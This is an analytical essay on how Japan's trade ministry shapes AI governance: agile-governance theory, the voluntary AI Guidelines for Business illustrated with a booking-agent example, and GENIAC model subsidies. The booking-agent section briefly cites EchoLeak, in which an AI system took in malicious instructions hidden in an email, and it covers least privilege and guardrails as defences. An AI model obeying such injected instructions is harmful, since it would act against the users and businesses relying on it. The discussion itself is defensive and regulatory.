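# Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and AI governance

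## METI's place in Japanese AI policy and its idea of agile governance

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) is responsible for industrial policy and foreign trade. On artificial intelligence (AI), it writes voluntary guidance for companies and funds the development of Japanese models. Much of its work goes through agencies. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO) distributes METI's research money, including funding for GENIAC, a programme for Japanese AI model developers. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) is a research institute under the ministry. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to both METI and the Digital Agency, houses the secretariat of the Japan AI Safety Institute.

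The Cabinet Office, not METI, directs Japanese AI policy as a whole. Its AI Policy Study Group is the central body for both regulating and promoting AI, according to a 2025 white paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The group published its interim report on 4 February 2025, and the cabinet put forward the bill for the AI Promotion Act that month. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) has its own AI guidance. The expert conference it has convened since October 2016 drafted guidelines for AI research in 2017 and issued guidelines for AI use in 2019. Companies had guidance from both ministries to read until April 2024, when MIC and METI published their joint AI Guidelines for Business. The Digital Agency builds shared government infrastructure, such as digital identity and public data registries.

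Almost all of METI's AI guidance is soft law, meaning published rules or advice that carry no legal obligation or penalty. METI bases this preference on a theory called agile governance, which it developed between 2019 and early 2022, before the boom in generative AI.

### The Governance Innovation reports

In 2019 METI set up a Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0. Since its 2016 science and technology plan, the government has used "Society 5.0" to mean a future in which sensors, data and AI closely link the digital and physical worlds, benefiting both the economy and social welfare. The number places it after the hunter-gatherer, agrarian, industrial and information ages. The economist Noriyuki Yanagawa of the University of Tokyo chaired the group, whose other members were mostly professors, commercial lawyers and company executives. By 2022 they included the lead counsel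 of Airbnb Japan but nobody from a consumer organisation.

The group's first report, *Governance Innovation* (METI 2020), published in July 2020, describes conventional regulation as a system in which a legislature lays down detailed duties, an authority inspects from time to time, and courts punish breaches. The group thought this had worked when society changed slowly, people collected the data and made the decisions, and business stayed within national borders. Software undermines each of those conditions. Sensors produce more data than inspectors can read, a learning system may act in ways its makers did not foresee, and national laws have limited reach abroad. In his preface, Yanagawa added that Japan takes a long time to revise its laws, possibly because lawmakers are so anxious to avoid mistakes. Companies also know far more than ministries about what their own systems do. A government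 loses control over new risks if it removes rules, but may block useful products if it adds them.

The group wanted a system that would combine what it called governance for, of and by innovation. METI's *Agile Governance Update* (2022) has examples of each. Governance *for* innovation means updating rules that obstruct a new business or leave its legality in doubt, as Japan did in 2018 with a law that made home-sharing explicitly legal. Governance *of* innovation means controlling the risks. The *Update* cites Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, abandoned a smart-city project in May 2020 after residents objected to its plans for their data. Governance *by* innovation means using new technology to do the checking. A Japanese plant that handles high-pressure gas normally has to shut down once a year for a safety inspection, but since 2017 a plant with networked sensors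 and advanced risk management has been able to run for up to eight years without stopping.

To reconcile these aims, METI's group proposed goal-based laws, which name the value a company must protect and leave the method open, instead of rule-based laws, which list what the company must do. Companies, officials, engineers and users would write non-binding guidelines and standards on how to meet these broad legal goals in code. The group also wanted companies to "comply and explain" by meeting the goal and showing publicly how they had done so. This is stricter than the "comply or explain" approach of corporate governance codes, which excuses a company from complying if it gives a good explanation.

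### The cycle

Ver. 2 of the report, from July 2021, turned the proposal into a procedure. As METI's study group described it, an organisation practising agile governance goes through six steps:

1. **Conditions and risks.** It studies its surroundings, including technology, markets, law and public attitudes, and the risks that arise from them.
2. **Goals.** It works out whom its product affects, for better and worse, and decides what balance to aim for.
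3. **Design.** It builds a system to reach the goals. "System" covers technology, rules such as terms of service, and organisation, such as a department for complaints. The design should give users real choices and offer a remedy to people whom the product harms.
4. **Operation.** It runs the system, monitors it (with real-time data where possible) and tells the people affected about its goals, risks and results.
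5. **Evaluation.** It checks whether it has met the goals. If it has not, it goes back to design.
6. **Re-analysis.** It asks whether outside conditions have changed so much that the goals themselves need revision. If they have, it sets new ones and starts again.

The loop from evaluation back to design is the plan-do-check-act routine of ordinary quality management, as the paper acknowledges. The paper adds an outer loop, in which the goals change too. It argues that a word like "safety" has no fixed meaning once a product keeps changing in use. An engineer can analyse the dangers of a simple machine at the design stage, but the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk moves when a system learns or connects to other systems nobody foresaw.

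An organisation that may revise its goals may also lower them. The proposed safeguard is a hierarchy, with happiness and liberty at the top, values such as human rights and democracy next, and concrete objectives at the bottom. The METI update adds that constitutional values change only slowly and after wide deliberation, while rapid revision is for particular services, such as a network of delivery drones. This protects constitutional values well enough, but it does less for the concrete objectives, where a company has the most room to loosen a standard and present the change as learning.

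In principle everyone runs the cycle, including ministries, but companies play the central part because they have the information. Hiroki Habuka, the METI official who led the work, said in a talk that government should facilitate rulemaking and provide basic infrastructure and standards, while businesses should take an active part in designing rules. The state would still set the ultimate goals in law and keep the courts, the sanctions and the shared infrastructure of trust. It would also help decide which risks belong to regulation and which to companies or markets, a task the authors call "governance of governance". The authors accept that detailed rules may still be right where an accident could be catastrophic, as at a nuclear power plant.

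The best worked example in the 2022 update is the Digital Platform Transparency Act, which took effect in 2021. It requires certain large online platforms to disclose their trading conditions, set up their own procedures for dealing fairly with business users, and send the government a report assessing their own performance. The Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry reviews the report, hears from the platforms' business partners, consumers and academics, and publishes the result. The platforms must then work to improve, but they choose how. METI's example of agile governance therefore relies on a statute that makes disclosure and reporting compulsory.

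Habuka was project lead for the 2020 report and lead author of the 2022 update, both times as a deputy director in METI's Digital Economy Division. He later moved to academia and has continued to argue for the model. The idea also had international backing. In 2018 METI, the World Economic Forum and the Asia Pacific Initiative founded a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Japan, which works on agile governance among other subjects. In June 2019 the G20 summit in Osaka adopted AI Principles that draw on those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

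### From a general theory to AI

A separate METI expert group applied the theory to AI. Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo chaired it, and its members came from law schools, companies such as NTT Data, Panasonic and Microsoft Japan, and, this time, also consumer organisations. An interim report, *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.0*, appeared in January 2021, and the revised version, METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), followed in July after public comments.

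The experts concluded that binding "horizontal" requirements, which would apply to AI in every sector, were "unnecessary at the moment". They cited industry opinion and the prospect of better-informed consumers, for whom the Consumer Affairs Agency had just written a handbook on AI. They also argued that risk depends more on how a technology is used than on the technology itself. People can easily notice and decline face recognition that unlocks a phone, but not cameras that follow crowds through a city, so a rule for all "face recognition" would cover uses that don't need it. Cars and medicine already had regulators with long experience of safety, and the experts preferred to leave AI in those fields to them. They also worried that a uniform standard modelled on large, experienced users of AI would discourage beginners.

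The argument about uses is good, but the two grounds the experts put first are weaker. Their evidence on industry came largely from comments companies and trade groups had sent the European Commission about its plans to regulate AI. Many of these favoured soft law, but many also accepted, in theory, binding rules for high-risk uses if the scope was narrow. Opinion on rules for remote biometric identification was generally favourable. On consumers, the experts wrote that better literacy would not solve the problem unless companies supplied proper information. The car industry also fits poorly with the claim that law cannot keep up, since a regulator that knows the product can apparently write binding rules in time. By METI's own account, Japan had already revised its Road Traffic Act for cars that drive themselves under set conditions, and the transport ministry had announced matching safety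 standards in March 2020.

The experts proposed a non-binding guideline instead of legislation, at a level between abstract principles and company practice. An industry group had tried to turn AI principles into in-house rules and found that it needed intermediate guidance. METI published a first version on 9 July 2021, the same day as the expert report. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, a consultation on it ran until 15 September. METI published the revised text on 28 January 2022 as *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1* (2022).

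The document has fourteen main "action targets", which follow the agile cycle in order. A company that develops or operates AI should understand the harm its systems might do, gauge public acceptance, and assess its own competence. It should consider setting goals for AI governance, compare its systems against them, and close the gaps. People who do not design or operate this arrangement should then check that it works. A company may skip any of four steps if it is ready to explain why: assessing its competence, setting goals, disclosing its governance publicly, and seeking outside opinion. For the first two, the reason must be that the potential harm is minor.

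Hypothetical cases illustrate the targets. In one, a firm that buys its AI from outside assumes that only the developer needs expertise. User complaints mount until the firm discovers that it understands the technology too poorly even to talk to its supplier. Companies may use or ignore these cases. METI calls the full text a "living document", open to revision through the same cycle it recommends.

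### Candour and checking

This approach depends on companies telling outsiders things that may hurt them, and METI's own documents give reasons to doubt that they will. The 2022 update discusses Facebook, whose internal research found that Instagram worsened suicidal thoughts or eating disorders in some teenage girls. The public learned of the findings from a former employee. The update also cites a 2018 METI survey on Japan's Corporate Governance Code, in which 28% of responding companies said they complied only formally and had yet to put some measures into real effect. The survey was not about AI, but it concerned a soft-law code, and the figure comes from the companies' own answers. The Governance Guidelines add that companies may treat their unpublished near misses as intellectual property, although other firms could learn a great deal from them.

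In February 2021, Habuka and a METI colleague, Hirofumi Sugano, presented the draft reports to the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA). According to JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #9* (2021), AI vendors had failed to convey to clients why risk assessment was necessary, and clients were not asking for it. The discussion also covered executives who conceal internal fraud. The proposed remedy was sanctions and stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that disclosing fraud would be less risky for a company than concealing it.

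The model also assumes that ministries can judge a company's account of itself. If they know too little to write detailed rules, they may know too little to do this either. The study group replies that auditors, certification bodies and users can also check, and that insurers could collect and share data on accidents. This seems plausible for gas plants, where pressure has an agreed definition and sensors can measure it. It was much less plausible for AI in 2021, when the expert group itself noted that the quality of an opaque system was hard to measure.

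Alongside dialogue, METI's 2022 update proposes strict criminal liability, which requires no proof of fault, for those involved in an incident. The update says that current law, which bases liability on whether a company broke a specific duty, rewards firms for doing no more than formally complying. Under the proposal, if the risk was foreseeable, the company would hand over information and pay compensation. If it was not, prosecutors would hold off on prosecuting as long as the company cooperated with investigators and promised improvements. A company that refused would face heavy fines and lose its product's certification.

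This would give companies a reason to share information. But it takes effect only after a visible accident, and a lending algorithm that quietly disfavours one group may never cause one. It also requires officials to tell foreseeable failures from unforeseeable ones, and they may not know enough to do so.

The European Commission took a different approach in April 2021, proposing checks on high-risk AI before sale, monitoring by public authorities afterwards, and penalties. Some of the people the Japanese experts spoke with worried that even a voluntary list would become obligatory in practice and add to their costs.

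METI's AI guidance adopted the cycle but left out the sanctions and anything like the platform law's compulsory reports. METI's expert group conceded that companies might have too little incentive to use a voluntary guideline, and suggested extra points in public procurement for those that respected the AI principles. For monitoring, the group thought it might be better to "loosely grasp" how many companies used the guideline, for instance through a survey. It left enforcement and civil liability for later discussion.

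## The AI Guidelines for Business: what they ask of companies and how they are revised

The AI Guidelines for Business ("the Guidelines") of April 2024 merged MIC's two sets of guidelines, on AI research and AI use, with METI's Governance Guidelines. Before publishing them, the ministries consulted about 100 experts from companies, research and consumer groups and invited public comments. Like the earlier guidelines, the Guidelines are voluntary.

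According to MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026), MIC's two documents went into the Guidelines' common principles and the duties for each role. METI's supplied the structure of the part on governance inside a company, which follows the agile cycle.

### Why, what and how

The current text, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), has a main part and an appendix. The main part sets out three values that AI should serve (the "why") and the principles companies should follow (the "what"). The values are human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The appendix provides methods, checklists and case studies (the "how"). The ministries want companies to match their precautions to the likelihood and severity of harm, and do not expect anyone to carry out the whole appendix.

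Duties depend on a company's role. An AI developer builds or trains models, an AI provider puts AI into a product or service and supplies it to others, and an AI business user uses such a product or service in its work. One company may hold several roles, and public bodies count as businesses. The Guidelines don't cover private individuals or those who merely supply data, so a company that takes in data is responsible for it.

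Ten principles cover all three roles. Each company should apply the first seven itself: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The other three, education, fair competition and innovation, require cooperation with the rest of society. For example, companies should not build or use AI meant to manipulate people's decisions or emotions, and the transparency principle does not require them to publish source code. A table in MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.2): Appendix* (2026) lists 13 additional items for developers, 11 for providers and 7 for business users.

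Further guidance applies to the most advanced systems through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began after their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. The process produced principles for everyone involved in AI and an eleven-point code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. Under the code, developers should test whether a model could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, attack computer networks or copy itself, and should publish reports on its abilities and limits. Since February 2025 they have been able to report on their own compliance through the OECD, and 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese companies, had done so by March 2026. An MIC negotiator represents Japan in the G7 talks on the process. METI's role, as co-author of the Guidelines, is to bring the results to Japanese companies.

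Version 1.2 extended this layer to more companies but loosened its already voluntary terms for developers of the most capable models. All companies involved in AI should now act in line with the general Hiroshima principles, whereas the previous version addressed only those handling advanced systems. For developers of advanced systems, the tracked changes in the appendix show that the wording on the code of conduct went from "should comply" to "desirable to refer to". MIC and METI's *Fiscal 2025 Updates to the AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) describes the Hiroshima revisions only as a partial change in the documents the guidelines refer to.

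### A travel-booking agent

Suppose a software firm fine-tunes an existing language model on travel data and builds it into an agent, a system that acts by itself towards a goal. The agent searches for flights and hotels and books them. The firm sells it to a travel agency. (The appendix has a similar example, in which an airline offers a booking agent directly to travellers.)

The firm first has to work out its role. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Version 1.2 counts this as "training", so the firm is a developer even though another company made the original model. Because it also sells the finished agent, it is a provider too. The travel agency is the business user. If the firm had only written instructions for the model, or let the model look up the agency's hotel list while answering, the parameters would have stayed the same and the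 firm would have been only a provider. Yuka Minoda, a lawyer writing in the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), advises companies not to treat their role as fixed, since it depends on how they use AI.

As developer, the firm should check that nobody has tampered with the model it starts from. It should choose suitable training data and check it for bias. If one kind of customer dominates the data, the agent may recommend that group's favourite hotels to everyone. The firm should also document its work and handle only the data it needs. The ministries warn that when a language model explains why it chose a flight, it produces plausible reasons, not an account of how it reached the decision. An auditor would therefore do better to rely on logs of what the agent did.

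Much of the advice specific to agents is for the provider, which should give each user and system only the permissions the work requires, a practice known as least privilege. Here that might mean that the agent can search fares and reserve seats but cannot open other customers' records or issue refunds. The provider should also keep a list of approved outside systems and block connections to all others. At an MIC committee meeting in December 2025, a member named Sakuma cited a vulnerability called EchoLeak to explain why access matters, according to MIC's *Summary of the 28th Meeting of the AI Governance Study Group* (2025). In EchoLeak, which researchers reported that June, an AI system picked up malicious instructions from an email without anyone clicking on a link. Least privilege doesn't prevent such an attack, but it limits what the attacker can reach.

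The provider should also record inputs and outputs, prepare to roll the system back or shut it off, and consider insurance to cover compensation. It should require a person to decide at certain points, chosen by importance. The appendix gives criteria for choosing them, including the rights at stake, the AI's reliability compared with a human's, and the time available. Paying for a non-refundable ticket would presumably need a person's approval, while sorting search results would not.

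The travel agency should use the agent within the limits the firm has set, test it before relying on it, and arrange to keep logs. Its staff should step in where an output could cause serious harm. They should not enter customers' personal data without consent if the firm plans to train on what they type. They should also report incidents, and warning signs of incidents, to the firm.

Human approval is the hardest part to get right. Kozuka, another member of the MIC committee, pointed out that it means different things for the two companies, since the client can approve actions only if the provider has first designed its contracts to allow it. A colleague, Hayashi, feared that approval would become a formality once the agent had narrowed the options and supplied the reasons. An MIC official replied that people should still make important decisions about life and property, but that too many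 checks would defeat the purpose of using an agent. The Guidelines give criteria for this balance but set no threshold, so one agency could require approval for every booking and another only for those above a million yen, and both could claim to have followed them.

The firm and the agency have to settle the rest by contract. METI first published guidance on this in June 2018, in its *Contract Guidelines on Utilization of AI and Data*, and added a checklist in 2025. MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) sorts AI contracts into three types, each with different points to negotiate: using a general-purpose service, customising one, and developing something new. Adapting an agent for one agency would be customisation, where the parties need to agree who bears the loss if the fault lies in the original model, the fine-tuning or the agency's instructions.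 This is sensible advice for two companies with lawyers, but it helps the traveller less, because the traveller has no say in the contract.

### How the ministries revise the text

METI official Shiho Nagano said in *Latest Developments in AI Governance Policy* (2025) that the ministries update the Guidelines about once or twice a year, with no fixed schedule. So far they have issued version 1.01 on 22 November 2024, version 1.1 on 28 March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Each ministry has its own expert committee. The Japan AI Safety Institute serves as joint secretariat for METI's committee. The minutes of that committee, unlike those of MIC's, do not name the speakers. The ministries also survey businesses on topics including how far they use the Guidelines.

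METI's committee began work on version 1.2 on 20 November 2025. The opening speaker conceded that the Guidelines had grown too long and covered too much, according to METI's *Minutes of the Seventh Study Group on the AI Guidelines for Business* (2025). Members said that companies could not always tell which role they held. Many firms that call themselves AI developers only build applications on other companies' models, which makes them providers under the Guidelines. Members also said it was unclear where an AI agent's responsibility ends and a human's begins, and asked for advice on this.

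By February the ministries had drafted definitions of AI agents and of "physical AI", meaning systems such as self-driving cars and warehouse robots that sense their surroundings and act on them. METI's *Minutes of the Eighth Study Group on the AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) record that one member wanted to mention agents but leave the definition and specific risks for a later year, because the OECD was still working on its own definition. Others welcomed the additions, though one of them wanted a clear warning that the definitions might change. The ministries kept both definitions and put "agentic AI", a broader term for systems that use several agents, in a footnote.

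Members disagreed more about how much detail the text should include than about whether to contain agents. In February one member proposed running agents in an isolated environment, or sandbox, and minimising their permissions, but was unsure whether such general security advice belonged in the text. In March a member complained that the security principle still called only for reasonable measures given current technology, and asked for specific ones such as sandboxing. Minimising permissions, known as least privilege, went into the appendix, but the principle keeps its general wording in the ministries' outline of the final version.

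Other comments had more effect. In December Takagi, a member of MIC's committee, objected that the draft made guardrails against malicious instructions the developer's job, although providers now design much of an agent. The published appendix includes guardrails and safe prompt design among the provider's tasks. Version 1.2 also defines "training" as setting or improving a model's parameters, and "inference" as computing an output from new data. These definitions settle the booking firm's role, which the earlier text left unclear.

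The ministries have not solved the problem of length. In the tracked-changes edition of the appendix, the sixth of nine parts begins on page 192. At METI's last meeting before publication, a member said that business users, the largest group of readers, found the Guidelines too long and too difficult, and suggested separate guidance for them. Yet METI's *Minutes of the Ninth Study Group on the AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) show that members at the same meeting also asked for more on code-generating AI, international standards and civil liability. A committee of experts will nearly always find something worth adding, and nobody in this process has the job of cutting. METI's remedy is a draft handbook for beginners, and MIC's is a chatbot that directs readers to the relevant passages. One member thought that people in charge of AI products still wouldn't know what to do after reading the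 handbook, and wanted a worked example based on a real case.

### The law behind the Guidelines

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Under the Act, businesses should try to use AI actively and must cooperate with government AI policy, but they face no penalty if they do not. The Act also created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the Prime Minister chairs and all cabinet ministers, including METI's, belong to. Senior officials from the ministries meet under it to coordinate. METI helps set national policy through the Headquarters and then, with MIC, writes the practical guidance for companies.

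Article 13 of the Act requires the government to draw up a general guideline on the proper development and use of AI, which the Headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025. This guideline does not name the AI Guidelines for Business, but it encourages companies to use international standards and other guidelines. Some members of METI's committee saw this as an indirect legal basis for the business guidelines and wanted the new version to explain it. The ministries were more cautious. In the published preface, they mention the Act in one sentence and the Article 13 guideline in a footnote, and claim no new legal status. One committee member suggested that a future version 2.0 could match the two sets of guidelines point by point.

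The government also adopts an AI Basic Plan under the Act and revises it every year. The second plan, from July 2026, places more emphasis on changing how organisations work and make decisions.

### Does a voluntary text bind anyone?

Companies can disregard the guidelines without punishment, which is an obvious criticism of them. Defenders reply that Japanese companies rarely feel free to do so. Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo make this case in a review summarised in KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*. They argue that voluntary guidelines can act as real constraints because Japanese ministries have long steered business through non-binding recommendations, companies care about compliance and reputation, and organised business works closely with government.

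This is plausible for well-known companies. The appendix describes AI governance at ten of them, including NEC, Fujitsu, IBM and Amazon Web Services, all of which have reputations to protect. It is less plausible for small suppliers that the public has never heard of. Wang and Yokoyama's evidence is mostly about adoption, not compliance. They report that personal use of generative AI rose sharply after the Act passed, but that smaller firms did not close the gap with large ones in using AI. They also warn that voluntary compliance gives poor protection against rare, severe events, and that a law centred on promoting AI may make it harder to introduce regulation later.

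Public procurement, the incentive METI's experts suggested in 2021, may put more pressure on suppliers. In May 2025 the government adopted a guideline for its own purchases and use of generative AI that takes the AI Guidelines for Business into account, which gives companies that want government contracts a commercial reason to know them. Private buyers have found the Guidelines harder to use. A member of METI's committee said that discussions with companies about how to apply them when ordering AI from one another had reached no clear conclusion.

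Defenders can also point out that the Guidelines supplement binding rules on personal data, intellectual property and particular industries, and that a company that breaks those rules faces the usual consequences regardless of the Guidelines. This is a good answer where such a rule exists, but many of the duties in the booking example, such as least privilege or a list of approved systems, have no obvious counterpart in those laws.

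The strongest argument for the voluntary approach is speed. Members asked for material on agents in November 2025, and companies had it by the end of March 2026. A statute would very likely have taken longer. But the ministries could act quickly partly because they avoided the question of who pays when an agent goes wrong, which is the most important one in such cases. New guidance cannot create a right to compensation. A draft guide to interpreting existing civil liability law in AI cases went out for public comment in February 2026, but such a guide does not change the law either.

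The booking agent might buy a ticket the traveller never wanted, or fail to cancel a hotel, even if the firm set permissions carefully and the agency approved the purchase. Both would have followed the Guidelines, and the traveller would still have lost money. Current law does not make clear whether the user, the provider or the developer would be responsible, according to *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (Jiji Press, 2026). A government panel of 12 experts, led by Joji Shishido of the University of Tokyo, first met to discuss this question at the Digital Agency on 24 November 2026. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, told the panel he wanted to avoid "a vacuum of responsibility". The panel aims to report as early as June 2027.

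## GENIAC and the public money behind Japanese AI models

METI also pays some of the companies that its Guidelines address. In February 2024, two months before their first version came out, METI and NEDO started the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC). It subsidises foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

### Too few computers, too many imports

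Training such a model takes a great deal of computing power, and Japan had little. The country's largest AI computer, at AIST, had a capacity of 0.8 exaflops, or 0.8 billion billion calculations a second, according to METI official Suginoo's slides on the government's extra budget for fiscal 2023. Developers could rent more computing power from cloud companies, mostly foreign ones. Japanese firms hold only about 30% of the domestic market for basic cloud services, according to the OECD's *METI Subsidies for AI Computational Resources under the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026).

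METI also worries about the "digital deficit", the amount by which Japan's payments abroad for things like cloud services, online advertising and film and music licences exceed its earnings from them. METI official Yuta Akimoto (2025), in *Strengthening Generative AI Development*, put the deficit at 6.7 trillion yen for 2024 and warned that it could reach about 10 trillion yen in 2030, more than Japan spent on imported crude oil in 2021. METI got the 2030 figure by assuming that the growth of 2020 to 2023 would continue. Better Japanese AI models would do little to reduce the part of the deficit that comes from streaming licences and advertising.

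In its February 2026 research plan, METI argues more broadly that a country's ability to build foundation models may decide how far it can use generative AI and what it can invent with it. METI also cites the government's AI Strategy Council, which warned in May 2023 that the technology moves too fast for traditional state-led development and said that support should respect the market as far as possible. For GENIAC, METI therefore asked developers for ideas and funded the ones it selected, rather than choosing a design or a national champion itself.

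### How a grant works

NEDO's *Call for Proposals: Development of Competitive Generative AI Foundation Models (GENIAC)* (2026) sets the rules for the fourth and latest cycle. Companies and universities may apply if they have a research base in Japan. Japanese subsidiaries of foreign firms are also eligible if they commit to developing models in Japan for the long term. Applicants can build a model from scratch, continue training an existing one, or fine-tune a model made in Japan. The model used for continued training may be foreign, so some "Japanese" models can be built on American or Chinese ones.

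METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau screens the applications first. NEDO and its outside experts then judge the technology and the business plan, and METI approves the result. Reviewers consider whether the idea is new, whether the performance target is measurable and ambitious, and whether the team has experience and enough computing power lined up. Applicants gain points for planning to test the model with users during the grant, and more if the users are companies abroad. They also gain points for promising to raise wages or for holding an official certificate as a good employer of women, parents or young people. The review is not public, but NEDO publishes the reviewers' names with the results.

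The grant covers half of a large company's eligible costs and two thirds of a smaller company's. Most of the money is for renting computing power and preparing data. In the first cycle, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure supplied the computing power. Recipients now find their own supplier, though METI's rules don't allow them to rent from universities or public research institutes.

In return, recipients must test their models regularly, send METI and NEDO the results, and publish benchmark scores at the end. They may not train on the benchmark data, because that would inflate the scores. They must also share what they learned about building the model, for example in a blog post, but they can keep the model, code and data private. For five years afterwards, they must report annually on how they are commercialising the work, and NEDO can reclaim some or all of the grant if the work makes money.

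GENIAC also pays for data that developers can't easily find online. Akimoto's examples include call-centre conversations from SoftBank, camera footage of shops and building sites from Safie, and robot movements from the AI Robot Association. Seminars and matching events put developers in touch with each other and with possible customers.

### Four cycles

METI and NEDO chose 53 projects in the first three cycles, 20 of them in the second. They chose another 16 in the fourth, according to METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026).

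| Cycle | Development period | Ceiling on subsidies | Share paid (smaller firms / large firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February–August 2024 | 9.4 billion yen, over two calls | all / half |
| 2 | October 2024–April 2025 | 24.5 billion yen | two thirds / half |
| 3 | August 2025–March 2026 | 10 billion yen | two thirds / half |
| 4 | July 2026–January 2027 (planned) | 10 billion yen | two thirds / half |

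The ceilings on what NEDO could award in each call add up to 53.9 billion yen, but actual spending may be lower. Most projects get about six months. In the fourth cycle, a developer that builds a model from scratch and tests it with users can ask for up to a year.

The first cycle was meant to give developers basic experience, and much of the work was on general language models. Akimoto says two of the projects each built a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch that beat GPT-4o in Japanese, but names neither the test nor the developers. GPT-4o was OpenAI's flagship when the cycle ended, so this was an achievement for a six-month grant. NEDO went further in the rules for a later GENIAC contest, where it described the models from the computing programme as level with the best in the world.

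ABEJA, a Tokyo AI company, has received a grant in every cycle. It built Japanese language models in the first two, and its second project aimed to compress models to make them cheaper to specialise. In the third cycle it turned to agents that can plan, use tools and handle long documents, as its representative Kyo Hattori explained at the kickoff event covered by GENIAC (2025). For the fourth it is building a car maintenance agent with the company IDOM, according to Washinmura's *ABEJA Selected for Fourth Phase of NEDO's 'GENIAC' Project* (2026), and it now presents its work as a response to a shortage of mechanics and the loss of their know-how.

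Karakuri, another repeat recipient, used its second-cycle grant to build a customer support AI agent that reads documents and operates software through the screen. Its representative said the agent was strong at these tasks but did not compare it with a leading foreign agent. In the third cycle, Karakuri set out to add speech because much support work happens by phone.

Other projects in METI's *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program* for the second cycle covered self-driving cars, drug discovery, regional climate and anime. The third cycle added surgery and construction sites. This shift away from competing directly with much richer American companies is sensible, but it makes the results harder to judge, because a model for Japanese building sites may have no obvious rival to compare it with.

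### Robots, factory data and prizes

In May 2026 METI extended GENIAC to industrial data and robots. METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026) announced nine projects on preparing company data for AI, and two on models that directly control machines such as drones and self-driving vehicles. The reasoning is that developers have already used much of the public web, while Japanese manufacturers hold data that nobody else has. The funding caps were 3 billion yen for the data projects and 20 billion yen for the robotics models. METI (2026) requires robotics developers to test their models where customers will use them, such as in a factory or on a public road.

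The GENIAC-PRIZE contest, which began in 2025, rewards finished applications instead of paying for development in advance. The first contest offered about 780 million yen in three areas, according to NEDO: agents for manufacturing and customer support, AI for official examination work such as patent review, and AI safety. METI's *GENIAC-PRIZE 2026 to be Launched as an AI Contest* (2026) announces prizes of up to 600 million yen for easing the workload of essential workers and 30 million yen for students who build an open model for robots and other physical AI. The students can also use up to 400 million yen worth of computing.

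### The larger sums

GENIAC is a small part of METI's spending on AI. The extra budget for fiscal 2023 set aside 29 billion yen for AI development and 156.6 billion for computers. In 2024 METI approved subsidies of up to 72.5 billion yen for five cloud projects, including up to 50.1 billion for one company, Sakura Internet. Akimoto reports that METI-backed cloud projects, including some from an earlier budget, had about 9.8 exaflops in place by March 2025 and should reach 60 by March 2028.

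The same extra budget gave AIST 40 billion yen to raise its own capacity from 0.8 to 4.25 exaflops. AIST's supercomputer, ABCI, is meant to serve developers of advanced general models as well as researchers. ABCI's *Advance Notice* offers these developers a 15% discount from July 2026 if they reserve at least 32 computing nodes for at least 90 days.

The biggest award for a single AI model came on 30 June 2026, when METI announced 387.3 billion yen for a multimodal foundation model to serve as a basis for controlling robots, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026). The model handles images, video and sound as well as text. The award covers the project's first year and is about seven times the combined ceilings of GENIAC's four cycles. Noetra, a new company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, leads the project. METI plans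 to give more in later years but has not announced those awards. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* forecasts a total of about 1 trillion yen over five years.

Noetra is due to release its first model as early as this fiscal year, which ends in March 2027, and an improved one every year. AIST leads longer-term research alongside it. The two will release the models' weights (their trained parameters) within Japan, according to NEDO's *Multimodal Foundation Model Development for AI Robots and Physical AI*. According to GENIAC (2026), Noetra planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers in the first year. It also plans a computing centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which Japan Industry News expects to be running by June 2028, so the first models will have to be trained on other machines.

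METI's chip policy is larger still. Its research plan allows up to 1.542 trillion yen for Rapidus, a company trying to make cutting-edge chips in Hokkaido. METI has raised this ceiling in stages after reviews by outside experts. The government has also promised more than 10 trillion yen of public support for AI and chips by fiscal 2030. Akimoto divides this into about 6 trillion yen of grants and commissioned research and at least 4 trillion yen of financial support, such as investments and loan guarantees, some of which the state may get back.

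### What the money has bought

GENIAC has produced working models and given dozens of teams experience training them. Some of that experience has moved into the Noetra project. Preferred Networks, which worked on a large dataset and language model in GENIAC's second cycle, announced that it is investing in Noetra and taking part in its project (Preferred Networks, 2026).

Japan is still behind on general models. At a briefing with NEDO in February 2026, METI said the first step towards physical AI was a model that matched the basic performance of open models Japanese companies already use. This is the first goal of the country's most expensive AI project. NEDO's summary of the Noetra project also says that Japan's specialised models still depend on foreign ones, after two years of GENIAC.

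METI's formal targets are not enough to judge whether the money was well spent. Across the wider research programme that funds GENIAC, METI aims for at least 80% of projects to meet their goals and at least half of the technologies to be in practical use about three years after funding ends. Applicants propose their own performance goals, so the first target partly measures how cautious they were. The second is a better measure, but even for the first cycle, the three years don't end until August 2027.

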